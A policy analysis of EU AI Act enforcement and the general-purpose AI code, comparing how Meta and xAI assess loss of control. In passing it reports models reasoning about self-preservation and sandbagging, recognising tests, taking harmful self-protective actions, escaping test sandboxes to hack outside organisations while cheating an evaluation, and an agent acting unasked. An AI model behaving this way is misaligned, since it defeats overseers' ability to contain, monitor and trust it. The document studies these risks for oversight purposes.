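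Meta also repeated the pressure experiment on a variant without refusal training. Under the harshest prompt, the model reasoned strategically about the test in 30.1 percent of its answers, twice the April figure, though the change of variant may explain part of the rise. Some of this reasoning was about self-preservation, including the thought that showing too much ability would lead to a shutdown. The model usually still answered properly, and its accuracy fell by less than three points. Meta noted that a model may strategise more than its written reasoning shows.

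The fall from 47.7 to 1.1 percent on Agentic Misalignment is the most striking improvement and the hardest to interpret. The model wrote that it might be under evaluation in about 79 percent of runs, and Meta found a statistically significant difference between those runs and the rest. The new version may have learned either to avoid blackmail or to recognise a well-known test, and the benchmark cannot show which.

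The July rating follows from Meta's own criteria, since Muse Spark 1.1 narrowly passed one checkpoint and fell short in the enhanced evaluations. However, the rating only reflects how capable the model was in July, and the trend in the table suggests that a later model could exceed Meta's reference levels.

### The breach during testing

Four weeks later, Meta disclosed an incident that none of these tests had measured. One of its models gained access to the internet during testing and hacked an outside organisation, according to *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026). Meta blamed a mistake by the partner running the evaluation.

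The partner's mistake explains how the model got online, but does not by itself explain why it attacked a real organisation. Testers of hacking skills tell a model to break into things, so it may have mistaken a real system for part of the exercise. Even if so, the people in charge failed to direct the model reliably throughout the attack. If they could stop the attack once they noticed it, it was not a loss of control in Meta's sense.

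The incident therefore does not contradict the July rating, but it does show how narrow that rating is. Meta rates a model on whether it could defeat testing or monitoring, but the failure here was in containment, which Meta's framework leaves to future research. The rating also assumes a sealed test environment, and this one was not sealed. A signatory would have had five days to report a serious breach to the AI Office, whereas Meta commits in its framework only to report critical incidents "as appropriate".

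On 2 September, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 but held back the mode with the most reasoning until it had finished additional safety testing (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). In November, Meta employees raised concerns about actions that its Muse agent had taken without being asked, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). They feared that it was mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. Such harm is well below what the framework counts as catastrophic, but it is an example of an agent in everyday use acting without instructions.

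### xAI's measure of loss of control

xAI published a draft risk management framework in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months, and missed that date. The revised version appeared on 20 August 2025, three weeks after the company had signed the safety chapter. For loss of control, it set one numerical condition for releasing a model, a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK.

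MASK first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say the opposite and measures how often it lies. Under xAI's limit, a model that lied in 49 percent of these cases could go on sale. Two of the company's models came close to that limit. Their model cards, which report test results, gave rates of 43 percent for Grok 4 in August 2025 and 49 percent that November for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering.

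Critics call this a poor proxy for loss of control. The code's definition concerns whether people can direct, modify and shut down a model, and MASK tests none of these. It measures what a model says in a conversation, while researchers worry about what an agent does with access to tools. Meta's results support the criticism. In April Muse Spark was honest in 89.1 percent of cases on MASK, among the best scores of the models Meta tested, but it took harmful actions to protect itself or its goals in nearly half of the Agentic Misalignment cases.

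The measure has some merit. People oversee a model partly by asking it questions, so a model that lies under pressure is harder to control, and Meta includes MASK among its own tests for that reason. Outsiders can also check whether a company keeps to a published number, and xAI said it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. The measure is weak because it uses MASK alone and sets the limit so high.

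If the two companies score the benchmark in the same way, Meta's example minimum of 40 percent honesty would allow up to 60 percent lying, which is looser than xAI's threshold. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, by far the least honest of the models in Meta's comparison, scored 44.1 percent in April and 40.5 percent in July. It would have passed Meta's test both times and failed xAI's. Unlike xAI, Meta also looks at several other kinds of evidence.

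xAI's public limit does not fit the safety chapter well either. The chapter asks for tiers based on capabilities, including one that the company's models have not yet reached, and a dishonesty rate describes a tendency. xAI may have met these conditions in the unredacted framework that signatories have to send to the AI Office, where outsiders cannot see it. If the limit on MASK is all there is, the company is not doing what it signed.

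### Both companies beside the safety chapter

Neither the code nor the companies' frameworks settle how much risk is too much. METR (2025) compared company frameworks that March and noted no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. The documents can still be compared on what each company must do and whom it must answer to. xAI's obligations in the table come mostly from signing the code, and Meta's from promises it can rewrite on its own.

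| | Safety chapter | Meta (2026 framework) | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of loss of control | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Humans cannot direct, modify, contain or shut down a system with significant potential impact, and cannot feasibly regain that ability | The chapter's, by signature |
| Mandatory scenarios | The company must write its own for loss of control | Four, on the failure of testing and monitoring; containment left to research | Must write its own under the chapter |
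| Thresholds | Set by the company; measurable and based on capabilities | Two-stage capability tests, with example limits of at least 40% honesty on MASK and at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment | Dishonesty below 50% on MASK (August 2025 framework) |
| External evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | "Where appropriate"; Apollo Research tested Muse Spark | Required, with two exceptions |
| Report to a regulator | Full Model Report to the AI Office by release | Public report on each frontier model; summaries of internal-use risks to authorities "as appropriate" | Full Model Report to the AI Office by release |
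| Incident reporting | Initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Critical incidents "as appropriate", with no deadline | Initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

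## Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Before then, it could ask Meta and xAI how they guarded against loss of control but could not force them to answer. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a notice the Commission published on 3 August, lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The notice does not limit that duty to companies that signed the code, so the Commission seems to expect Meta to assess the risk as well.

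### What the Commission can now do

The Commission's powers increase in severity, as Christoph explained in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Under Article 91, the Commission can demand information, such as technical documentation and reports on a model's risks. If the response is inadequate, or if the Scientific Panel (60 independent experts who advise the AI Office) warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the Commission to test the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code.

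Article 93 allows the Commission to require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before demanding access or measures. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

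If the AI Office doubted Meta's conclusion that Muse Spark 1.1 posed a "moderate or lower" risk of loss of control, it could first demand the full test results. If it still had doubts, it could test for itself how often the model evades monitors. If the model did so more often than Meta had reported, the Office could require better monitoring or order Meta to withdraw the model. Withdrawal would work because Meta runs Muse Spark on its own servers.

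### The largest possible fine

Article 101 caps fines at 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is lower than under the EU's data protection law (4 percent) or the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms (6 percent). Article 101's cap also applies to companies that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model. Christoph gives a cap of 1 percent or €7.5 million for these failures, but that figure comes from Article 99, which covers false information given to national authorities, among other things.

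Meta reported about $201 billion in revenue for 2025. Three percent of that is about $6 billion, or roughly €5.3 billion at that year's average exchange rate. A fine imposed in 2027 would depend on Meta's revenue for 2026. The Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, so the fine could be far smaller.

The cap on xAI's fines depends on whose turnover counts, which the Act does not settle. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover, and Grok's provider is SpaceXAI LLC, a subsidiary of SpaceX. On a literal reading, only the subsidiary's revenue counts. If that revenue is below €500 million a year, the cap is €15 million, because 3 percent of the revenue would be less than that.

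If the Commission instead counted the turnover of the whole SpaceX group, every €10 billion would add €300 million to the cap. EU competition law normally treats a parent company and a subsidiary it wholly owns as a single "undertaking", and the Court of Justice has used the same concept to set the maximum fine under data protection law. The wording of the AI Act favours counting only the provider's own turnover, because Article 99 uses "undertaking" and Article 101 does not. However, the Commission would have good reason to argue for the group's turnover, since a large company could otherwise lower its maximum fine by keeping its models in a subsidiary with little revenue.

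### Dialogue first, with a small staff

The European Commission document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice. In these informal exchanges, its staff examine how a company assesses and reduces systemic risks, ask questions and press for improvements. The AI Office has held them since 2025 and promised to continue and, if anything, intensify them after August. It may use its formal powers when a dialogue falls short.

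The approach suits a field with no settled way to measure loss of control, because the regulator can learn from the companies while it corrects them. Its weakness is that companies can decline to cooperate. Before August, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos. IAPP reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began.

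Published figures for the AI Office's staff vary because they count different things. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives a Commission official's figure of 145 people in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The regulation and compliance team and the AI safety team together have 72 people, half of the AI Office, and Touzet's and Stan's figures are each about the size of one of these teams.

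The only real discrepancy is in the size of the AI safety unit. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen put it at more than 40 people in a written answer to a member of the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, while the official gave a figure of 38. Virkkunen's answer predates August, so a few people may have left in the meantime, or the Commission may have counted differently.

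The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if the two teams received all of them, they would have 110 people in total. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office now also supervises AI products whose maker developed the underlying model, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms, including X and Instagram.

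Touzet's answer to the shortage was to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. The code's drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under the safety chapter, and 72 people could plausibly supervise that many if they had little else to do. But evaluating a model independently takes far more work than reading a company's report on it, and Christoph noted that few outside experts are qualified to do it.

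### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. They were titled "Simple request for information", which Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, considered misleading. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he wrote that the requests showed the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and carry systemic risk, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way.

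That last expectation matters to Meta because it makes the chapters the standard even for a company that signed none of them. Mätzler's wording may be looser than the requests', but it fits the Commission's earlier suggestion that non-signatories compare their measures with the code.

Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen described the topics in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft by people or by an AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

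Some of these questions concern loss of control. The Commission counts self-exfiltration, in which a model steals itself, as a serious incident. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel in October that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a simple request gets a second one, and can be fined if it still does not answer.

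It is not publicly known whether Meta or xAI received a request. The Commission did not identify the recipients (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026), and a spokesman said only that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, MLex, 2026). Meta did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it, but neither did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Mistral.

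Virkkunen's criteria allow only a weak guess about which of the two companies received questions. Both have published at least one summary of training data, so neither was an obvious target for the copyright questions unless it had ignored the informal ones. On safety, Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in "very close dialogue" with them in previous months. A company that hasn't signed the code seems less likely to have had such contact, which makes Meta a more likely recipient than xAI. But Meta may have talked to the AI Office regularly without signing.

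### The Hugging Face intrusion and the questions that followed

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. Stan reported that they had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and that they were trying to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. OpenAI had previously objected to the code's treatment of loss of control as too speculative.

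Experts told Soares that the incident illustrated both loss of control and the use of AI for cyberattacks. Nobody instructed the models to attack Hugging Face, so OpenAI had failed to direct them reliably, which is the first element of the code's definition of loss of control. It is less clear whether OpenAI lost the ability to shut them down. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

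Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to Constantin, citing Euronews. Before August, the AI Office had said it would seek cooperation first and use its formal powers if that fell short.

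In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. This question is also relevant to Meta's models, because Meta's low rating for Muse Spark relied partly on monitors that read the model's written reasoning.

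The next step may be a formal investigation. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The pace would be similar to enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened its first case against X within months of those rules taking effect, though Christoph noted that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

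A case about the incidents would first have to overcome Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as a test of whether the law covers models that escape.

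There are three replies to that objection:

- Article 2 does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and a model that attacks another company's servers has left the laboratory. But the Act had planned field trials in mind, and an escape is an accident.
- The exemption ends once a model is on the market. Stan described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, so OpenAI may already have been selling it.
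- The Commission holds that duties for models with systemic risk apply from the start of the large pre-training run. On this view, the breach is evidence of inadequate risk assessment, which is the theory that Bloomberg's sources described.

The third reply matters most for loss of control, because a company could lose control of a model long before selling it. If a court rejected that reply, the AI Office could do little about such a model until its release. The safety chapter would then matter more than the Act before release, since signatories such as xAI agree to assess and contain risks during development.

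One of Meta's models also hacked an outside organisation during testing that summer, and Borak listed Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic when describing the incidents that preceded the August requests. Reports of the October and November questions name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission may have asked Meta privately or considered its incident less serious.

### Whether Muse and Grok carry systemic risk in the EU

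The extra duties apply to a model only if it is on the EU market, or on its way there, and carries systemic risk. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of such models, but the Commission's August notice on enforcement names none. Whether Meta's Muse models and the current Grok models meet these conditions therefore has to be judged from indirect evidence.

Grok 4.5 and its fine-tuned successor, Grok 4.6, are almost certainly on the EU market. xAI published the EU's summary of training content for them and named a representative in Estonia, which it would have had little reason to do for models it was keeping out of Europe. Its signature of the safety chapter suggests that it regards at least one of its models as carrying systemic risk, but the Commission also lets companies without such a model sign.

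A rough calculation suggests the same conclusion. Training a language model on text takes about six operations per parameter for each token. xAI reported more than 10 trillion (10^13) tokens of text for Grok 4.5. A model trained on one pass through that text would reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations at about 170 billion parameters, or fewer once images, audio and video are included. If the design activates only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count. Whether Grok 4.5 reaches the threshold therefore depends on its size, since a model with three billion parameters trained on the same text would use only about 2 × 10^23 operations.

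Muse's position in Europe is less certain. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 in its Meta AI app and on its website, and planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses within weeks (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Europeans use these services, and a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a product offered there. However, Meta did not specify in its announcement which countries would get Muse, so its availability in the EU is unconfirmed.

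Meta applied its safety framework to Muse Spark, which suggests that the model may count as a systemic-risk model under the Act. The framework covers models that either pass 10^26 operations, in which case the Act presumes systemic risk, or are expected by Meta to be unusually capable, which is close to the Act's other ground for the classification.

Meta has also claimed that it can now reach the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computation. Muse Spark itself may have taken more than that, because a developer can use such savings to train a better model, and Kahn reported that Meta planned larger models in the same family. The Act's presumption depends on computation, so if a model that once took 5 × 10^25 operations now takes 5 × 10^24, its developer could build an equally capable one without crossing the threshold. The Commission would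 then have to show that the model's capabilities justify the classification.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026 and said it matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, but published no benchmarks. If Meta's claim is true, Muse Wonder has high-impact capabilities under the Act and so carries systemic risk, however little computation it took. Meta's obligations depend on whether it publishes the model's weights only if the model does not carry systemic risk, a condition Constantin omitted.

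### Grok's images and the Digital Services Act

xAI's most serious known trouble with the Commission has come under a different law. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many used it to undress them or put them in sexual poses. At least 23,000 of the images were sexual abuse material depicting children, according to the figure Vergnolle cites. The Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which was still open in early December 2026.

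The Digital Services Act governs the platforms where content spreads, while the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models govern the companies that develop those models.

| | AI Act, general-purpose models | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | The developer of the model | The operator of the online service |
| When the strictest duties apply | The model carries systemic risk | The service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
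| Company concerned | SpaceXAI, for Grok | X, for spreading what Grok produced |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | 6 percent of turnover |

The main issue is whether X assessed the risks of its own service. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok. In one, X acknowledged that people who spread child abuse material work hard to evade controls, but still rated the risk as low. Vergnolle argued that Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, so X should have included Grok in the reports.

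Signing the safety chapter did not protect xAI in this case and had little bearing on it, because a company could thoroughly assess the chapter's four compulsory risks and still release an image generator that digitally undresses children. The AI Act has also banned AI tools made for this purpose since December 2026, a year after the scandal began.

The case still offers some evidence about xAI's safety work. Internal documents suggested that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, including the month xAI signed the chapter. A team that small would struggle to write risk scenarios, test a model for weeks and answer outside evaluators, as the chapter requires. xAI may have since hired more people or given this work to others, and the AI Office can now demand that information.

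### Signatories and holdouts since August

By early December 2026, the Commission had taken no public step that treated signatories and holdouts differently. It had announced no evaluation, order or fine involving any provider of a general-purpose model, and had not disclosed whether Meta received more questions than companies that signed. The two companies it questioned most visibly, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed the full code, and the questions were more likely prompted by their incidents than by their signatures.

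The Commission may be treating signatories and non-signatories differently in private. Its decision to spare companies it was already in close dialogue with probably helped signatories, because those that signed the safety chapter must send their frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office. If so, Meta is already answering more questions than its competitors, but developers deciding whether to sign cannot see this.

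## Whether holdouts weaken the code

Meta's refusal would have weakened the code, even though the AI Act still binds Meta, if a voluntary code works only when nearly every large developer adopts it, refusing has few consequences for a company, and each refusal encourages others or lowers standards. There are now sixteen months of evidence to test these premises against.

### Who signed, who left and who never joined

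Some parts of the code are useful even if only one company follows them. OpenAI's Model Reports, for example, are equally useful to the AI Office whether or not Meta sends any. Other benefits depend on wide adoption. The AI Office can compare companies only if they report in similar ways, and a signatory that pays for outside evaluators is at a disadvantage if its competitors do not.

The leading developers that signed the code are all still on the European Commission's list of signatories, although the list has become shorter. More than 25 companies had signed by the time the rules began to apply, TechInformed reported, and there were 29 in February 2026, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on EU digital rules. By August there were 21, but the companies that left do not develop the most advanced models.

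The Commission did not explain the departures on its page. Some companies may have withdrawn because fines were about to become possible, and others may have realised that they did not count as providers of general-purpose models. Either way, the departures did little to weaken the safety chapter, since the drafters did not write it for companies of this kind.

The absence of Chinese developers is more serious. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list, and TechInformed noted in 2025 that no company based in China had signed. The Act applies to them, as to Meta, if they place models on the EU market, but the EU has less leverage over them. Meta has a large European business and runs its Muse models on its own servers, so it has much to lose from a fine or an order to withdraw a model. A developer that earns little in Europe and publishes its weights has less to fear, because the EU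 might struggle to collect a fine and a withdrawal would stop only new downloads.

Some Chinese companies have signed other voluntary AI commitments. In May 2024 the UK government announced that the Chinese developer Zhipu had joined Meta, xAI and 13 others in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, signed both sections of a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission (2026). No regulator oversaw the 2024 commitments, and the labelling code does not cover training data or severe risks. These are only two cases, but they suggest that Chinese developers object to something in the Code of Practice or its supervision rather than to signing in general.

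### What refusing costs

No visible penalty has followed from refusing, so any extra cost to Meta so far has been private, in staff time and lawyers' fees.

A small model shows why this matters for other companies' decisions. A provider that cares only about money signs when the added cost of the code's measures is less than what it saves in proving compliance and in expected penalties:

C < A + P × (B + D)

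- C is the yearly cost of measures in the code that the company would not otherwise take.
- A is the paperwork that it avoids by signing, such as a gap analysis, whether or not the AI Office ever follows up.
- P is the chance that the AI Office examines the company closely in a given year.
- B is the extra cost of answering such an examination without the code to point to.
- D is the reduction in expected fines, once an examination has begun, that comes from having signed.

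The following numbers are invented. The code's measures cost €12 million a year, the avoided paperwork is worth €2 million a year, and an examination costs a non-signatory €10 million more than a signatory. The fine for a breach is €500 million. An examination ends in a fine 10 percent of the time for a non-signatory and 4 percent of the time for a signatory, so signing cuts the expected fine per examination from €50 million to €20 million. The total yearly saving from signing, in millions of euros, is therefore 2 + 40P, where P is the probability of an examination in a given year.

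| Chance of a close examination each year | Saving on paperwork | Expected saving on answers | Expected saving on fines | Total saving | Decision at a cost of €12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | €2m | €5m | €15m | €22m | Sign |
| 25 percent | €2m | €2.5m | €7.5m | €12m | Indifferent |
| 10 percent | €2m | €1m | €3m | €6m | Refuse |

The company in this example refuses when enforcement is unlikely, even though the possible fine is more than 40 times the yearly cost of the code. The measures might cost more for a developer that publishes its weights. At €30 million, that developer would sign only if the chance of an examination were above 70 percent.

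The AI Office can make signing cheaper than refusing by examining only non-signatories more often. If it examines one signatory in ten each year, a non-signatory with the same 10 percent chance of being examined saves only €6 million by signing, but signing becomes cheaper once its chance exceeds 20 percent. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph made the same argument without numbers, saying that non-signatories have a tangible reason to sign if the Office visibly questions them more. The questioning has to be visible because companies act on the chance of examination they expect.

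The model leaves out several considerations. Signing may win public trust, and refusing may win favour with politicians who dislike European regulation. A company may also worry about committing to a standard that rises every year. The burden of the safety chapter has probably fallen for Meta since 2025, because Meta now keeps the weights of its most capable models to itself and already assesses loss of control. It still hasn't signed, which suggests that it has other reasons too. It may want to avoid the copyright chapter, expect little enforcement, or value the refusal for its own sake, and its public statements don't make clear which.

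### Whether refusals spread

The other large American developers did not follow Meta. Google and Anthropic had not yet announced a decision when Meta refused, and both then signed the full code.

Standards at the holdouts did not collapse either. Meta added loss of control to its safety framework nine months after refusing to sign, and xAI's second summary of its training data came closer to the copyright chapter it had rejected. Competition and public pressure may explain these changes better than the code does, but the changes are still hard to reconcile with the claim that a refusal lowers standards at every company.

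Refusals may have more influence while a code is being written. After Kaplan threatened in February 2025 not to sign, the drafters relaxed several requirements. They gave their own reasons, and Meta still refused the finished text, so the threat was at most one cause among several. But companies will have the same leverage again, because the European Commission has said the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, starting by July 2027. A company that wants to leave can then decline to sign the new version.

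A holdout can also reduce signatories' obligations, because the safety chapter lifts its security commitments for any model less capable than one whose weights are already publicly available for download. If a company outside the code publishes the weights of a very capable model, the exception covers every signatory's weaker models.

The danger is limited, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download. The signatory must still keep the overall risk acceptable and put safety mitigations in place. But a single developer's open release, in China or elsewhere, can change what the code requires of other companies.

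### The burden of proof, and what it does not replace

The argument against worrying about holdouts is that refusing the code changes how a company proves compliance but not its legal obligations. It must still assess systemic risks, answer formal requests for information and give the Commission's evaluators access. Judging from Mätzler's account of the first formal requests, the AI Office will assess the company against the code's chapters anyway.

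This reply is legally strong. On loss of control, it also helps that Meta now names the risk in its own framework, which would make it awkward for Meta to tell the Commission that the risk is too speculative to assess. In practice, though, the value of putting the burden of proof on a company depends on how well the AI Office can examine the evidence, and the Office has a small staff. Signatories to the safety chapter must send it a full Model Report by release, but it may have to ask a holdout for the same details item by item.

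Even with perfect enforcement, holdouts would make it somewhat harder for the AI Office to compare models. The code specifies what a Model Report contains, whereas Meta chooses what goes into its preparedness reports. If one company reports how often its model evades a monitor that reads its reasoning, and another reports only on a weaker monitor, the AI Office cannot tell which model is harder to control.

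Regulators outside the EU could lose too. Christoph hoped that the EU's system would produce information that other governments could reuse, which is easier if it comes in one form. The loss is limited, though, because even signatories set their own risk tiers and choose many of their own tests.

Companies and the European Commission are also working out common methods, largely without the holdouts. For example, the Commission published an analysis in October 2026 of who should be responsible for risk inside a company. It interprets Commitment 8 using the text's ordinary meaning, the surrounding law and the rule's purpose, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. Meta can read the analysis and use its checklist, but it has not made the commitment that the checklist covers.

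The main forum for such work is the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office set up in February 2026 and chairs. Its members are signatories that chose to join, and most did, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). Members discuss how to apply the commitments, share research findings and may comment on guidance documents. The AI Office must convene the Taskforce at least once a year and publishes summaries of its meetings, subject to commercial confidentiality.

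The Taskforce had reached its fourth meeting by 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The AI Office discussed how information on models' real-world use could complement tests before release, and the meeting also covered transparency about web crawling and copyright opt-outs.

Meta's Muse Spark often recognised when it was being tested before release, and data from ordinary use are one of the few checks on that problem. The Taskforce would have benefited from hearing how Meta handled it. Meta, in turn, loses an early say in how the AI Office interprets vague terms such as "state of the art", which it may later have to meet in some form anyway. It can still respond to formal public consultations, which the Taskforce does not replace.

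A regulator that interprets the rules mainly with the companies it supervises may come to share their view of what is reasonable. The Taskforce may consult outsiders, but this reduces the risk only if it does so regularly.

### Signing a single chapter

xAI's partial signature could be a way of keeping a reluctant company inside the code or an invitation to others to keep only the parts they like. The cost model shows that both can be true. The table divides the same invented €12 million cost, and the savings from signing, among the three chapters.

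| Chapter | Yearly cost | Saving if the chance of examination is 10 percent | Saving if it is 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | €3m | €4m | €10m |
| Copyright | €7.5m | €1m | €2m |
| Transparency | €1.5m | €1m | €2m |
| Whole code | €12m | €6m | €14m |

If companies had to sign the whole code or nothing, this one would refuse at 10 percent and sign at 30 percent. If it can choose chapters, it signs only the safety chapter at 10 percent, as xAI did, and every chapter except copyright at 30 percent. Letting companies choose therefore brings in those that would otherwise refuse, but loses commitments from those that would otherwise have signed everything.

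So far the first effect seems to have been stronger, since no other company has followed xAI in signing only part of the code. Full signatories could have withdrawn and signed again for fewer chapters, but doing so now would attract attention. A revised code would give them all a chance to drop chapters less conspicuously.

The Commission could limit the choice by requiring any company that signs the safety chapter to sign the transparency chapter too. In the example, a company would still sign both at 10 percent, since together they would cost €4.5 million and save €5 million. The rule would have cost xAI little, because the Act already requires most of the documentation. But xAI might have refused to sign at all, and the AI Office would then have lost xAI's commitments on loss of control by insisting on a documentation form.

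### What Meta signed in 2026

Meta's other decisions in 2026 help show what makes a company sign. In June, Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to let the federal government review its most capable models, according to Stanciuc's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), which relied on a New York Times report. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to offer their models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The reviews were voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to early testing.

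A month later Meta signed the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content, five days before the legal duties it supports took effect. Like the general-purpose code, it offers a recognised way of complying with part of the AI Act. Companies that build generative systems must mark images, audio and video with signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and offer a free tool for detecting them. Meta signed only the section for those companies, and xAI is not on the European Commission's list of signatories.

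Markus Reinisch, Meta's head of public policy in Europe, presented the signature as a continuation of labelling work that began in February 2024, and warned that too many labels would confuse people and add to the regulatory burden, PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported. Several things made signing attractive:

- The cost was low, because Meta was already doing some of the work and the measures were narrow and technical.
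- Meta had no year of grace, because fines of up to 3 percent of turnover were possible as soon as the duties applied.
- A company outside the labelling code has to prove that its own methods are at least as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as those in the code.

PPC Land added that each country's authorities would judge such proof separately. That would give most companies a strong incentive but Meta a weaker one, since the AI Office now supervises AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model. The other reasons fit the cost model well, as the measures are cheap and enforcement is a real prospect.

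Fear of penalties is a weaker explanation for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Meta signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by then part of SpaceX. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It asks companies for internal controls on their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 followed, but the consequences of missing them were unknown, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

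Meta also helped write the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation involving Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it at a state dinner. He then drafted the text, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). In August he had objected in a call with Trump to a proposed national AI regulator, and argued that anyone appointed to it should favour light-touch rules, according to *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026). An accord that the industry polices itself may have looked like a good alternative to that regulator. But the text leaves room for later laws, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), so the accord may not remain an alternative to regulation.

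The accord overlaps with the safety chapter. By signing the accord, Meta accepted outside assessment more firmly than in its own framework, which provides for it only "where appropriate". But under the accord, the auditors report to the company's own board, while signatories to the EU's safety chapter report to a regulator that can fine them.

| Arrangement | Who checks the company | Meta | xAI |
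|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI code, July 2025 | AI Office, with a full report by release | Refused | Safety chapter only |
| US federal model reviews, as of June 2026 | Federal government, before release | Had not agreed | Agreed |
| EU labelling code, July 2026 | AI Office or national authorities, looking at finished content | Signed as a provider | Not listed |
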